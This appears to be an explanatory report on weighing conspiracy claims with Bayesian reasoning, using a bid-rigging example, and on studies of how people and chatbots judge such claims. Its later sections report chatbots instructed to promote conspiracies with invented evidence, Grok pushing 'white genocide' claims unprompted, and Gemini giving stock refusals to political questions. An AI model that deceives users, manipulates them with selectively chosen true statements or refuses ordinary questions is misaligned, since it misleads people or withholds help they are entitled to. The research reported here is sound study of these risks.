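The shared mistake is the best evidence even though 95% of rings never make one, because it is much rarer still among honest firms.

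### Evidence that overlaps

Two pieces of evidence are independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, both when we assume the claim is true and when we assume it is false. The gap and the rotation are not independent because busy firms cause both. If the official had given rotation its full ratio of 3, she would have reached 86%.

Several reports from one source are easy to mistake for separate evidence. Suppose an anonymous letter accuses the firms, and a blog, a councillor and a radio station all repeat it. If the letter has a likelihood ratio of 3, it raises the probability from 76% to 90%. Counting it three times would multiply the odds by 27 and give 99%. Before treating reports as separate, the official should ask where each one got its information.

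The wrong total gets full weight because being busy doesn't cause two firms to make the same arithmetic error. It would get less weight if busy firms often hired the same consultant to prepare their bids.

### Evidence that is missing

The OECD (2025) lists about 50 warning signs of bid rigging, including firms that take turns winning, a large gap between the winning bid and the others, and identical miscalculations in different bids. It warns that none of them is proof, since a firm may have been too busy or have judged the cost differently.

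On a list that long, a few signs will turn up by chance even where nobody has colluded, so the official should also count the signs she looked for and did not find. One such sign is a winner subcontracting part of the work to the losers. Suppose this happens in 40% of counties with a ring and 10% of the others. If the county's records show that it never happened, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, and the probability of a ring falls from 76% to 68%.

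The absence of a leak is only weak evidence against the ring, because only six people would have to keep the secret. If a ring of this kind had a 10% chance of being exposed within three years, three years of silence would multiply the odds that it exists by 0.9 and lower the probability from 76% to 74%. The calculations below leave out both adjustments.

### Which inputs matter?

The next table changes one figure at a time and keeps the others as they were.

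| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability (5%) | 1% | 38% | 20% | 94% |
| Losing bids never close (4) | 2 | 61% | 8 | 86% |
| Winners rotate (1.5) | 1 | 68% | 3 | 86% |
| Same wrong total (10) | 1 | 24% | 46 | 94% |

Doubling a likelihood ratio has the same effect as doubling the prior odds, so an input matters more if we could be wrong about it by a larger factor. The rotation ratio is very unlikely to be below 1 or above 3, so it isn't worth arguing about. The starting probability and the shared mistake could each move the odds by a factor of 25 or more.

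The shared mistake is also the easiest piece of evidence for the official to check, by looking at the form the county sent out. If the form already had the wrong total, the likelihood ratio for the mistake is about 1 and the probability of a ring is 24%. If it didn't, and the firms had no consultant or supplier in common, most of the innocent causes are ruled out. If that cuts the rate of shared mistakes from 0.5% to 0.1% among honest firms and from 5% to 4.6% among rings, the ratio becomes 46 and the probability 94%.

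### Adding the auditors and the newspaper

A resident agrees with the official. The county's auditors examined the contracts last year and the local newspaper covered the story, but neither mentioned a ring, so she concludes that both know about it and are hiding it.

Suppose that, if there is a ring, the chance that the auditors know and keep quiet is 5%, and that if they do, the chance that the newspaper does too is 2%. The probability of the whole claim is

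0.76 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00076

or about 1 in 1,300. The evidence is the same, but the claim has gone from probable to very unlikely. Better evidence about the bids can't rescue it either. Even if the firms confessed, the wider claim would have a probability of only 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, because the bids tell us nothing about the auditors or the newspaper.

The resident needs evidence about those two. Suppose she finds that the chief auditor had his drive paved for free, and that this is 20 times as likely if he is hiding a ring as if a ring exists without his knowledge. Then, if there is a ring, the chance that he is hiding it rises from 5% to 51%. Or suppose she finds that Cedar's owner also owns the newspaper. That could raise the 2% to 50%, because the two silences would then have a common cause.

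She could also explain the auditors' report without accusing them of corruption. Auditors who checked only that the sums were right and the lowest bid won would have missed a bidding ring. This explanation weakens the claim much less than assuming corruption would, because careless or limited audits are far more common than corrupt ones.

### Denials, confessions and anonymous letters

We have to weigh testimony like any other evidence, by asking how likely the person would be to give it if the claim were false.

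Guilty and innocent firms both nearly always deny being in a cartel, so a denial is very weak evidence of innocence, and it isn't evidence of guilt either. If 95% of guilty firms and 99% of innocent ones would deny it, the likelihood ratio is 0.96, and a denial barely changes the probability of guilt.

*The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) gives a way to calculate how strongly a biased person's claim counts as evidence. A completely biased source says whatever suits its side, an impartial expert tells the truth, and an impartial source who knows nothing answers at random. Suppose a witness has an 80% chance of speaking from bias and is otherwise right nine times in ten. If he wants people to believe in a ring, the probability that he alleges one is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% if it exists and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% if it doesn't, so his allegation is only about 1.2 times as likely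 if the ring exists. If he wants people not to believe in it, he alleges one only when he isn't speaking from bias. The probabilities are then 18% and 2%, so his allegation is 9 times as likely if the ring exists.

An accusation from a paving firm in the next county that keeps losing to these three is therefore weak evidence. The same accusation is much stronger evidence if it comes from Cedar's sales manager, unless he has just been sacked or hopes for a reward. In two experiments, the model predicted fairly well how people changed their minds after hearing from such sources.

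Confessions are usually strong evidence because they harm the person who makes them. Suppose Birch's estimator admits that he took Alder's price over the phone, and that 5% of guilty estimators would say this unprompted but only 0.05% of innocent ones would. A guilty estimator is then 100 times as likely to make this admission as an innocent one. Now suppose an investigator first tells him that the others have confessed and offers him immunity. Perhaps 20% of guilty estimators would then confess, but so would 1% of innocent ones. The pressure produces more confessions, but they are weaker evidence because the ratio falls to 20.

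Nobody can tell whether the writer of an anonymous letter has a grudge, so people tend to judge the writer by what the letter says. Experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* found that people see a source as more reliable when it makes a claim they already expected. That is reasonable up to a point, but it means the official's suspicion makes the letter look credible, so she can't then treat the letter as strong support for her suspicion.

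The letter becomes much more useful if it predicts something. Suppose it names the next winner and gives both losing bids to within 1%. Anyone who had noticed the rotation could guess the winner, but would find the losing bids much harder to guess. If an outsider had a 3% chance of guessing them and an insider would be right 90% of the time, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 30, even if we don't know who wrote the letter.

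Official denials of a plot raise the same problem, because people judge the official and the claim together. Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, simulated pairs of groups that disagreed about a claim but started with the same opinion of an authority. One group thought the claim was 80% likely to be true and the other 20%. The authority then rejected five such claims, and each group updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

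In most of the 243 pairs, the groups still disagreed at the end, and often they disagreed about the authority too. The believers had concluded that it was biased or didn't care about accuracy, which could make them distrust it on other subjects. The groups came to agree more often when they were unsure of their views, when they thought the authority valued accuracy, or when they thought it was inclined to favour the claim it was rejecting. Radkani and colleagues give the example of Arizona's Republican governor denying claims of fraud in the 2020 election. His denial went against his own side's interests, so it was stronger evidence than a Democrat's would have been.

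### How can someone reason correctly and stay wrong?

The simulated believers made no arithmetic mistakes. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, explain how this can happen. We usually test a belief together with side assumptions, such as the assumption that an inspector would notice a ring. If the inspector finds nothing, either the belief or the assumption must be wrong, and Bayes' rule divides the blame according to how probable each was beforehand.

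Let *h* be the claim that there is a ring and *a* the assumption that the inspector would report one. If both are true, a clean report is impossible. After a clean report *e*, the formula that Poth and Dolega use is

Pr(h | e) = Pr(h) × (1 − Pr(a | h)) / (1 − Pr(a | h) × Pr(h))

This multiplies the odds of a ring by 1 − Pr(a | h), the chance that the inspector would miss or hide a real one.

Suppose that a state inspector clears the three firms. The official thought a ring 76% likely and gave the inspector a 90% chance of reporting one if it existed, so her probability of a ring drops to 24%. The resident was 95% sure of the ring but gave the inspector only a 50% chance of reporting it, because she thinks the state protects local firms. Her probability drops to 90%. If trust in the inspector doesn't depend on whether there is a ring, the official's trust falls from 90% to 68% and the resident's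 from 50% to 5%. Both used the same rule, but the resident mostly lowered her trust in the inspector instead of her belief in the ring.

Her belief has still weakened a little. Poth and Dolega argue that a belief that keeps failing must eventually collapse, even if believers protect it each time. If five independent bodies cleared the firms and she trusted each 50%, her probability would fall to 37%. But if she gives the second body only the 5% trust she now has in the inspector, its report lowers her probability from 90.5% to 90.0%. Transferring distrust like this makes sense if the two bodies answer to the same people, but otherwise it lets her ignore evidence that should count.

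Protecting a belief from contrary evidence can be right. When Uranus departed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and then found Neptune. Poth and Dolega contrast this with people who believe that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips. If they see a photograph of him being vaccinated, they can say that he bribed the nurse to inject salt water.

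Poth and Dolega argue that the difference depends on the record behind each belief. Newton's theory had passed many tests, while the microchip theory had passed none, so the failure should have counted against the microchip theory itself. They admit that telling a good rescue from a desperate one can take time. Meanwhile, we can ask the resident why she was 95% sure to begin with. The bids justify 76% at most, and if the other 19 points came from the conviction that "they're all in it together", she has used a protective assumption twice.

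Something similar happened with the 2020 US election. Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2023), in *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election*, surveyed 1,642 Americans on 4 November, while six key states were still counting votes. They asked each person how likely their preferred candidate was to win without fraud and how likely fraud was to affect the result. They then showed each person a map of either a Biden or a Trump win, chosen at random, and asked about fraud again.

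Supporters of both parties believed more in fraud when a map showed their candidate losing and less when it showed him winning. The effect was larger for people who cared more about the result. A Bayesian model with no information about anyone's preferences predicted this pattern better than models of wishful thinking did, even though the pattern looks like wishful thinking. The model used only people's beliefs about how likely fraud was, who would win an honest vote, and which side fraud would help. According to Dartmouth's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (2023), about a third of the participants attributed a loss almost entirely to fraud.

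A hypothetical example shows how the beliefs combine. A voter gives her candidate a 90% chance of winning an honest vote, and a 30% chance of having that win stolen by the other side. The probability of an honest loss is then 10%, and the probability of a stolen victory is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. If he loses, she should put the chance of fraud at 27 / (27 + 10) = 73%. Someone equally suspicious of the other side who expected an even race should put it at 23%.

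Refuting one story about fraud therefore does little for a voter who still can't see how her candidate could have lost. It may help more to show her that he was never as far ahead as she thought. But the study doesn't show that her starting beliefs were reasonable, and her preference may have shaped them long before the survey. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* makes a similar point about how strong prior beliefs kept some people convinced that the election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure and sees evidence that is ten times as likely if she is wrong will still be 99% sure.

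### How sure do we need to be?

A probability of 76% doesn't tell the official what to do. That also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *H* be the harm done by acting if the firms are innocent, and *G* the gain from acting if they are guilty. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a ring is above

H / (H + G)

Suppose the county spends $6 million a year on paving. According to the CMA's *Rigged bids real costs*, bid rigging can raise prices by 20% or more, so a ring could be costing the county $1 million a year. The other figures below are invented and also cover one year.

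| Action | Harm if innocent | Gain if guilty | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the bid files quietly | $20,000 | $480,000 | 4% |
| Invite firms from other counties to bid | $100,000 | $400,000 | 20% |
| Accuse the firms in public | $4 million | $1 million | 80% |

The official should have compared the files before she noticed the shared mistake, when the probability was 24%. She should also invite other bidders, but she should not accuse anyone yet. The resident's claim about the auditors and the newspaper is too improbable to justify even the file check, unless the official finds evidence about them.

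The harm a mistake would do should affect how we act, but not how probable we think a claim is. People seem to confuse the two. Rigoli (2022), in *Deconstructing the Conspiratorial Mind*, proposes that people may accept a theory because wrongly rejecting it would be the worse mistake, even when the evidence favours another. His example is a young woman who badly wants children and hears that COVID-19 vaccines damage fertility. She hopes the rumour is false, but if she wrongly dismissed it she would lose what she wants most, so she comes to believe it, thinking that she is only following the evidence.

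Doyle's model shows how large this effect can be. It scores each explanation by the logarithm of its probability, plus or minus an amount for how satisfying it is. In the example that Tsapos reproduces, the evidence is nine times as likely without a conspiracy as with one, but the innocent explanation loses 4 points for being unsatisfying. Someone who initially thought a conspiracy 5% likely rejects the theory, but someone who thought it 20% likely accepts it, even though the evidence has lowered that probability to 2.7%. The 4-point penalty, which has nothing to do with whether the theory is true, has the same effect as multiplying the odds of a conspiracy by about 55.

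Tsapos thinks people often have no probabilities to work with, and studies what they would choose from the payoffs alone. One example concerns amateur detectives who have spent decades on the 1986 murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. A detective who adopts a conspiracy theory about the murder gets 50 points for solving the puzzle first if the theory is true, and −10 for looking like a crank if it is false. One who rejects the theory gets −2 for being fooled if it is true, and 10 for being sensible if it is false.

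The answer then depends on the rule:

- **Best possible outcome.** An optimist picks the option that could turn out best, and adopts the theory for the chance of 50.
- **Worst possible outcome.** A pessimist picks the option whose worst result is least bad, and rejects the theory, because −2 is better than −10.
- **Least regret.** Wrongly rejecting the theory leaves the detective 52 points worse off than he could have been, and wrongly adopting it only 20, so he adopts it.
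- **A mixture.** Giving the best outcome a weight of 0.7 and the worst 0.3 makes adopting worth 32 and rejecting 6.4, so he adopts it. (Tsapos gives 1.6 for rejecting, having put the weights on the wrong outcomes, but the choice is the same.)

In another of Tsapos's examples, a theory helps a group weaken its opponents. Adopting the theory is worth 50 if it is true and 30 if it is false, while rejecting it is worth −10 if it is true and −2 if it is false. Adopting it is the better choice under every rule, because it benefits the group even if the theory is false.

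Tsapos offers this mainly as a description of how sensible people come to commit to such theories, possibly without fully believing them. It would be useless as advice about what is true, since the optimist would adopt the theory even if its chance of being true were one in a million. Once we include probabilities, the same payoffs give a threshold, and the detective should adopt the theory only if its chance of being true is above 20 / (20 + 52), or 28%. In the other example the threshold is zero, which is a good reason not to trust a group's word for a theory that helps the group whether or not the theory is true.

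### What would change the verdict?

The official should decide what each result would mean before she looks for it, because otherwise she may treat whatever she finds as support. For the paving firms, she could write down that a wrong total on the county's own form would lower the probability to 24%. Files showing that one person had created both bids would raise it well above 90%, unless that person was a consultant whom both firms had hired openly. A sharp drop in prices after an outside firm began to bid would also favour a ring, but less strongly, because the newcomer might simply have lower costs.

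She should choose tests whose results she can't predict. Asking the owners whether they collude is a bad test, because she already knows they will say no. Checking whether the suspicious pattern stops after the firms learn of her inquiry isn't much better, since guilty firms may hide it, as they seem to have done in Kawai and Nakabayashi's experiment. For the same reason, the OECD advises officials to inquire without alerting the bidders.

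### What invented numbers can't do

Nobody has counted how often honest paving firms make the same mistake. Tsapos objects to methods like this one because such probabilities, and the values we put on outcomes, are hard to obtain. The objection is right about the exact figure, and anyone who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it. If the official had started from 1% and given her three items ratios of 2, 1 and 3, she would have reached 6%. If she had started from 20% and used ratios of 8, 3 and 30, she would have reached more than 99%.

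So it is safer to trust only conclusions that hold across a wide range of figures. One is that the auditors and the newspaper are very unlikely to be hiding the ring, because the probability stays under 1% even if we triple the chance that each of them would do it. The conclusion that there is probably a ring is less secure, and the difference between 76% and the 80% needed for a public accusation is meaningless.

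The method also can't account for an explanation nobody has thought of, so it makes sense to ask the accused what they think happened. The method does help two people find out why they disagree. If a colleague puts the chance of a ring at 24% and the official puts it at 76%, they may disagree only about the shared mistake, and they can settle that by looking at the county's form.

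## How well do people and AI systems judge such claims?

When they hear that an election was stolen or that a company is hiding something, most people decide quickly whether to believe it rather than working through eight steps, and many now ask a chatbot. Psychologists have tested these quick judgements by giving people a mix of true and false claims.

Counting right answers is a poor way to score such a test. Suppose Ana believes most of what she hears, Ben doubts most of it, and Carl rejects everything. Each judges two lists of 100 claims.

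| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right answers if 20 claims are true | Right answers if 80 claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 50% | 58 | 82 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 82 | 58 |
| Carl | 0% | 0% | 80 | 20 |

Ben looks like a much better judge than Ana on the first list and a much worse one on the second, although neither has changed how they judge claims. Carl scores 80 on the first list without considering the claims.

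Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two things that the score mixes up. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is the tendency to say "true" or "false" whatever the claim. Let *H* be the share of true claims that a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.9) = 1.28, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.1) = −1.28. Then

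discernment = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Ana and Ben both have a discernment of 1.28, but Ana leans towards belief, with a response bias of −0.64, and Ben leans towards disbelief, with a bias of +0.64.

The same rates show how strong each person's opinion is as evidence. If Ben believes a claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, compared with 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for Ana. If Ana rejects a claim, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, compared with 0.56 for Ben. So we learn more from people's opinions when they go against their usual tendency to believe or doubt such claims.

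Response bias can also depend on who is accused. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) separate the general tendency to say "true" from the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own views. Someone who believes every accusation against the other party and none against their own could look neutral on average.

### Doubters discern better but doubt too much

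Psychologists use the term conspiracy mentality for a general readiness to see events as the work of secret plots. They usually measure it by asking how much people agree with vague statements, such as that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions.

*To Believe or Not to Believe in Conspiracy Claims?* (2026) tested 331 French speakers from France, Switzerland and Belgium, and 576 English speakers from the United States and Britain. They judged both warranted claims, which good evidence supports, and unwarranted ones. People low in conspiracy mentality told the two apart better than people high in it, but underestimated how common conspiracies are.

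These two results are compatible. Suppose a doubter judges 50 true claims and 50 false ones, and accepts 30 of the true claims and two of the false ones. Her discernment is 2.0, well above Ana's and Ben's, so she judges individual claims well. But she accepted only 32 claims when 50 were true, so her acceptance rate is a poor estimate of the base rate.

*Blinded by the Lies or Lifting the Blinds?* linked discernment and response bias to different factors. In large surveys in Germany and Britain, people rated the credibility of eight plausible and eight implausible theories. Those who knew more about the news media, and those more willing to consider evidence against their own views, had better discernment. Conspiracy mentality was a key predictor of response bias. These are correlations, so they don't show that a course on the news media would make anyone a better judge.

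*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* found that people who reject conspiracy claims tend to reason slightly better, but that those who reject or believe them indiscriminately tend to reason worse.

The best response bias also depends on where someone lives, just as suitable prior odds depend on the reference class. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* notes that conspiracy mentality is typically more common in highly corrupt countries, where suspicion is more often right. A greater readiness to suspect officials could therefore be well calibrated in those countries.

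### Who decided which claims were plausible?

Someone has to sort the claims before discernment can be measured. Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff (2024) did this in two ways in *Just Because It's a Conspiracy Theory*, with 563 participants in all.

In the first study, the researchers invented some conspiracy theories, so that nobody could have heard of them, and had a pilot group rate how plausible each one was. They kept the three rated most plausible and the three rated least plausible. A new group then said how far they agreed with each theory and took tests of reasoning. People who did worse on a test of analytic thinking, or who found profound meaning in empty sentences, agreed more with the implausible theories. None of these measures was related to agreement with the plausible ones.

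The pilot ratings measure what most people find plausible, not what is true. One of the implausible theories claimed that the government of an invented country staged a terrorist attack on a train station to frighten voters. A participant who knew about Operation Northwoods might reasonably have rated this theory more plausible than the pilot group did.

The second study avoided this problem by controlling the evidence. Participants read about an event and several explanations for it, one of which was a conspiracy. Over three rounds they received new evidence, which supported the conspiracy for some and a different explanation for the others. When the evidence went against the conspiracy, people with a less rational thinking style agreed with it more than others did, but thinking style made no difference when the evidence supported it. So poor reasoning shows up as a failure to give up a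 conspiracy explanation when the evidence points elsewhere, rather than as a willingness to believe in conspiracies.

Most older research measured belief in conspiracy theories that were very probably false, so it could not distinguish people who suspect plots from people who accept unfounded claims of any kind.

When a test uses real claims, researchers can sort them into warranted and unwarranted only as well as the evidence at the time allows. In 1990, a researcher would have listed "the CIA owns Crypto AG" as unwarranted, and a participant who accepted it would have lost a mark for being right. Discernment tests therefore measure agreement with what is publicly known. That is usually what we want, since nobody should get credit for a lucky guess, but we can learn little from the tests about plots that are still hidden.

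### Can training improve judgement?

Most attempts to help people judge conspiracy theories have tried to reduce belief. *True discernment or blind scepticism?* (O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan, 2024) compared four methods with 1,766 participants. Two of the methods were forms of inoculation, which warns people about misleading arguments before they meet them. Both made people less likely to accept new, implausible theories.

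But according to University College Cork's *Critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories*, the usual techniques help less with plausible theories and may only encourage people to reject everything. In this report's terms, they may shift response bias towards disbelief without improving discernment.

The researchers had more success with a reminder not to reject an idea just because somebody has labelled it a conspiracy theory, which helped participants tell plausible theories from implausible ones. The training aimed at discernment did not reduce belief in the implausible theories, so the gain presumably came from how people treated the plausible ones.

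### A chatbot that argues people out of their beliefs

In the best-known experiment on AI and conspiracy theories, from early 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*). Some participants then discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The others talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

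The conversations lasted about eight minutes. In the first of the two main studies, belief in the chosen theory fell by 21% among those who discussed it, compared with 1% in the other group. The effect had not faded two months later. It was smaller, at about six points on a 100-point scale, for those who called the theory extremely important to them.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. That is impressive, but the model was told to argue against whatever the participant believed, so it did not have to decide whether each theory was true. It could argue using accurate claims because nearly all the theories were false.

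About 1.2% of participants, or around 26 people if that figure covers the whole sample, named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control. Their belief rose by an average of 6.5 points compared with the comparison group. This differed significantly from the effect on other theories, so the model seems to have treated true plots differently despite its instructions. But the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, too wide to show that a chatbot would leave true beliefs alone.

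Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that measuring belief before and after a conversation misses what happens during it. They read the published transcripts and found that resistance mattered most among the people most attached to their theories. Some of these people thought the chatbot was naive, and one called it a model that "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth".

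This complaint is sometimes a way to avoid the evidence, but it is fair when the chatbot's only sources are the accused.

### The same skill used the other way

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, including Pennycook and Rand, tested whether a chatbot could also persuade people to believe in conspiracies. They recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In all but one experiment, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

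The first three experiments had 2,724 participants and used GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4 Turbo, which stronger models have since replaced. The fourth used newer models from four companies. In the table, belief is on a 100-point scale, and the last column gives the share of the chatbot's checkable claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
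|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy beliefs as at correcting them, and its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. In the first experiment, people who talked to the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and cooperative, and their trust in AI rose more, than people who talked to the one that argued against it. So finding a chatbot informative and cooperative is not evidence that its claims are accurate.

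When told to argue for a theory, three of the newer models complied in 88 to 97% of conversations, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly will not argue for such theories. Stronger models are already in use, and these figures may not apply to them.

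Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely changed how well it refuted them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began to list facts. Belief in the theory fell by about 14 points in those conversations. The model evidently had enough information to distinguish many true claims from false ones, but used it only when instructed to.

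The instruction did not remove the effect completely, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. In each of the first three experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 5 to 12 points. Anyone can mislead people this way by listing odd but correct details, such as the man with an umbrella in Dallas, and leaving out the ordinary explanations.

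Some results are more encouraging. After the first experiment, a second chatbot corrected the false claims people had heard, and their belief fell to about six points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, the share who said they would post online in favour of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after the chatbot argued against it. When a chatbot argued for the theory, that share never rose by more than 9 points. People seem to want more evidence before repeating a claim in public than before privately believing it, which is sensible because a false public accusation does more harm.

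The researchers had an AI model with web search judge whether the theories were true. It rated 91% of them false and 2% true. With so few true theories, the experiments provide little evidence about whether chatbots talk people out of justified suspicions.

### What chatbots say to a curious user

Most people who ask a chatbot about a plot do not ask it to argue for one side. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate these users. In November 2024 they asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. Five were old, such as the claim that aircraft spread harmful chemicals, and four concerned recent events, such as the claim that Donald Trump staged the July 2024 attempt on his life.

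Some of the questions were neutral and others took the plot for granted, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The chatbots agreed slightly less with the leading questions, answering them with contrary facts 78% of the time, compared with 73% for neutral questions. This suggests that they weren't simply agreeing with suspicious users. But each question was asked on its own, and a user who keeps pressing for an hour might get a different result.

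The chatbots differed greatly. Perplexity was the most consistent at giving contrary facts and pointing to good sources. Google's Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly on political subjects. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had a "Fun Mode" that made jokes and avoided answering. Asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it replied that there was "evidence of smoke".

The chatbots treated the Kennedy assassination differently from the other topics. Nearly all of them described several theories and declined to choose among them. FitzGerald and colleagues count this as a weakness, partly because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, but they also suggest that the chatbots may have been reflecting questions about the case that are still open. Declining to choose can be correct when a matter is undecided, but the answer should make clear which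 parts are undecided. For example, it could say that the evidence against Lee Harvey Oswald is strong and that nobody has proved he had help. One chatbot instead hinted that "more truths" may come out, which is too vague to help the reader.

To deal with new theories, FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that chatbots should learn to recognise conspiracist ways of asking questions, whatever the topic, and firmly contradict them. This would fix the gaps they found, but it looks likely to produce a chatbot like Carl, because the wording of a question shows what the user suspects but not whether the suspicion is true. In 1996, for example, somebody might have asked why German intelligence had weakened a Swiss company's cipher machines. That question takes a plot for granted, just as the one about the CIA and Kennedy does, but Der Spiegel had just published good evidence for the plot.

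All nine theories in the study were false or unproved, so a chatbot that called every claim a baseless conspiracy theory would have done very well. The study could not show whether chatbots dismiss real plots. The chatbots it used are now two years old.

### When the training data end

AI systems judge claims under some conditions that human readers mostly don't face. For example, a language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, and unless it can search for news, it has no information about anything that came out later.

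If a model's training data ended in January 2020 and someone asked it that March whether the CIA had owned Crypto AG, the best answer from its data would have been that this was unproved. But The Washington Post had published the proof in February.

If a claimed plot has not been exposed, that silence multiplies the odds of the claim by about 1 − *L*, where *L* is the chance that a real plot would have come out. A model without access to news can infer less from silence, because it should count only the chance of exposure before its training data end. Suppose a real plot would have had an 80% chance of exposure by today, but only a 40% chance by the date when the data end. Silence up to today would multiply the odds by 0.2, while silence in the training data multiplies them only by 0.6. A model that starts at 50% and wrongly uses 0.2 arrives at 17% instead of 38%.

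Before a chatbot calls a recent claim unproved, it should therefore search for news, and if it can't, it should give the date when its information ends. This advice is an inference from how the models work, and FitzGerald and colleagues provide only indirect evidence for it. The chatbots they tested gave weaker answers to claims that Trump had staged the shooting or rigged the election than to older claims, such as those about 11 September 2001. But the chatbots dealt well with a recent claim that Democrats had created a hurricane, so age was not the only cause. Since all of these claims were false or unproved, the study doesn't show how a chatbot treats a real plot that has just come to light.

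Searching has its own risk, because early reports contain errors and news outlets often repeat one another.

### Evidence that somebody else selected

The county official could look at the form that went out to bidders. A chatbot usually has only what the user types, what it learned in training, and what it can find online. In a private matter such as a town's petrol prices, nearly all the evidence comes from the user, who is already suspicious.

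Suppose the driver tells a chatbot that the three stations have matched one another's price rises three times. In the earlier example, a matched rise had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If these were the only three rises, and the matches were independent, the ratio would be 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, which would raise the probability of a cartel from 5% to 15%. But she could send the same message after picking those three from thirty rises, and then the ratio would be almost exactly 1, because she could find three matches in thirty with or without a cartel.

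A chatbot can deal with this by asking how many price rises there were in total, whether she kept a log, and what the owners said. It can also answer conditionally, for example by saying that the prices suggest a cartel only if wholesale costs had not changed. A careful friend would ask the same questions, but a chatbot depends on them more because it has no other way to learn about the town. No experiment described here tested these questions.

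The company that offers a chatbot can give it instructions that the user never sees, as the researchers did in the 2026 experiments. A person who wants to check for this could ask for the best evidence on the other side and for the most ordinary explanation of each fact. This should help against arguments built from carefully chosen true statements, but that is also an inference. Costello and colleagues tested the instruction to use only accurate information, but it came from the chatbot's operator, in conversations meant to persuade. This leaves open whether the instruction works as well when a user types it, or improves a chatbot's own verdicts.

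### One mistake, many conversations

If many people ask the same chatbot about a rumour, they may all get the same wrong answer, whereas people who judge it separately can correct each other's mistakes. In May 2025, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about other things. It repeated the claim to users across a social network, while one person with the same belief would have reached only a few acquaintances.

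Repetition also makes a chatbot's opinion look better supported than it is. Suppose a chatbot's verdict that the stations "probably have a cartel" has a likelihood ratio of 4. One such verdict raises the probability from 5% to 17%. If three town councillors each ask the same chatbot and treat the answers as separate opinions, they will multiply the odds by 64 and reach 77%. But the three answers are only one piece of evidence, like several reports of the same anonymous letter. Asking a different company's model adds some evidence, but less than asking another independent person would, because the models learn from much of the same text.

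The same fact can make a careful check worth its cost. Suppose a thorough check of one claim costs $500 and cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 5%, and each wrong answer does $2 of harm. The check then prevents an average of 10 cents of harm per person, so it isn't worth making for a single reader, but it prevents $1,000 of harm if 10,000 people will ask a chatbot about the claim.

A company should test its model before release on a mix of proven, refuted and undecided claims about plots. It should report separately how many true claims and how many false ones the model accepts, because a model that dismisses everything could still get a high overall accuracy score. Some of the proven plots should have come to light after the model's training data ends. The test should also include similar accusations against opposing political parties, to detect the one-sided bias that Gawronski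 and colleagues describe in people. The method has a good record in studies of human judgement, but using it on chatbots in this way is still a proposal.

When a company discovers that its chatbot has misled people, it can tell them. The corrections in the 2026 experiments worked well, but people received them within minutes of the false claims, from a chatbot with access to the whole conversation. A notice sent weeks later might be much less effective.
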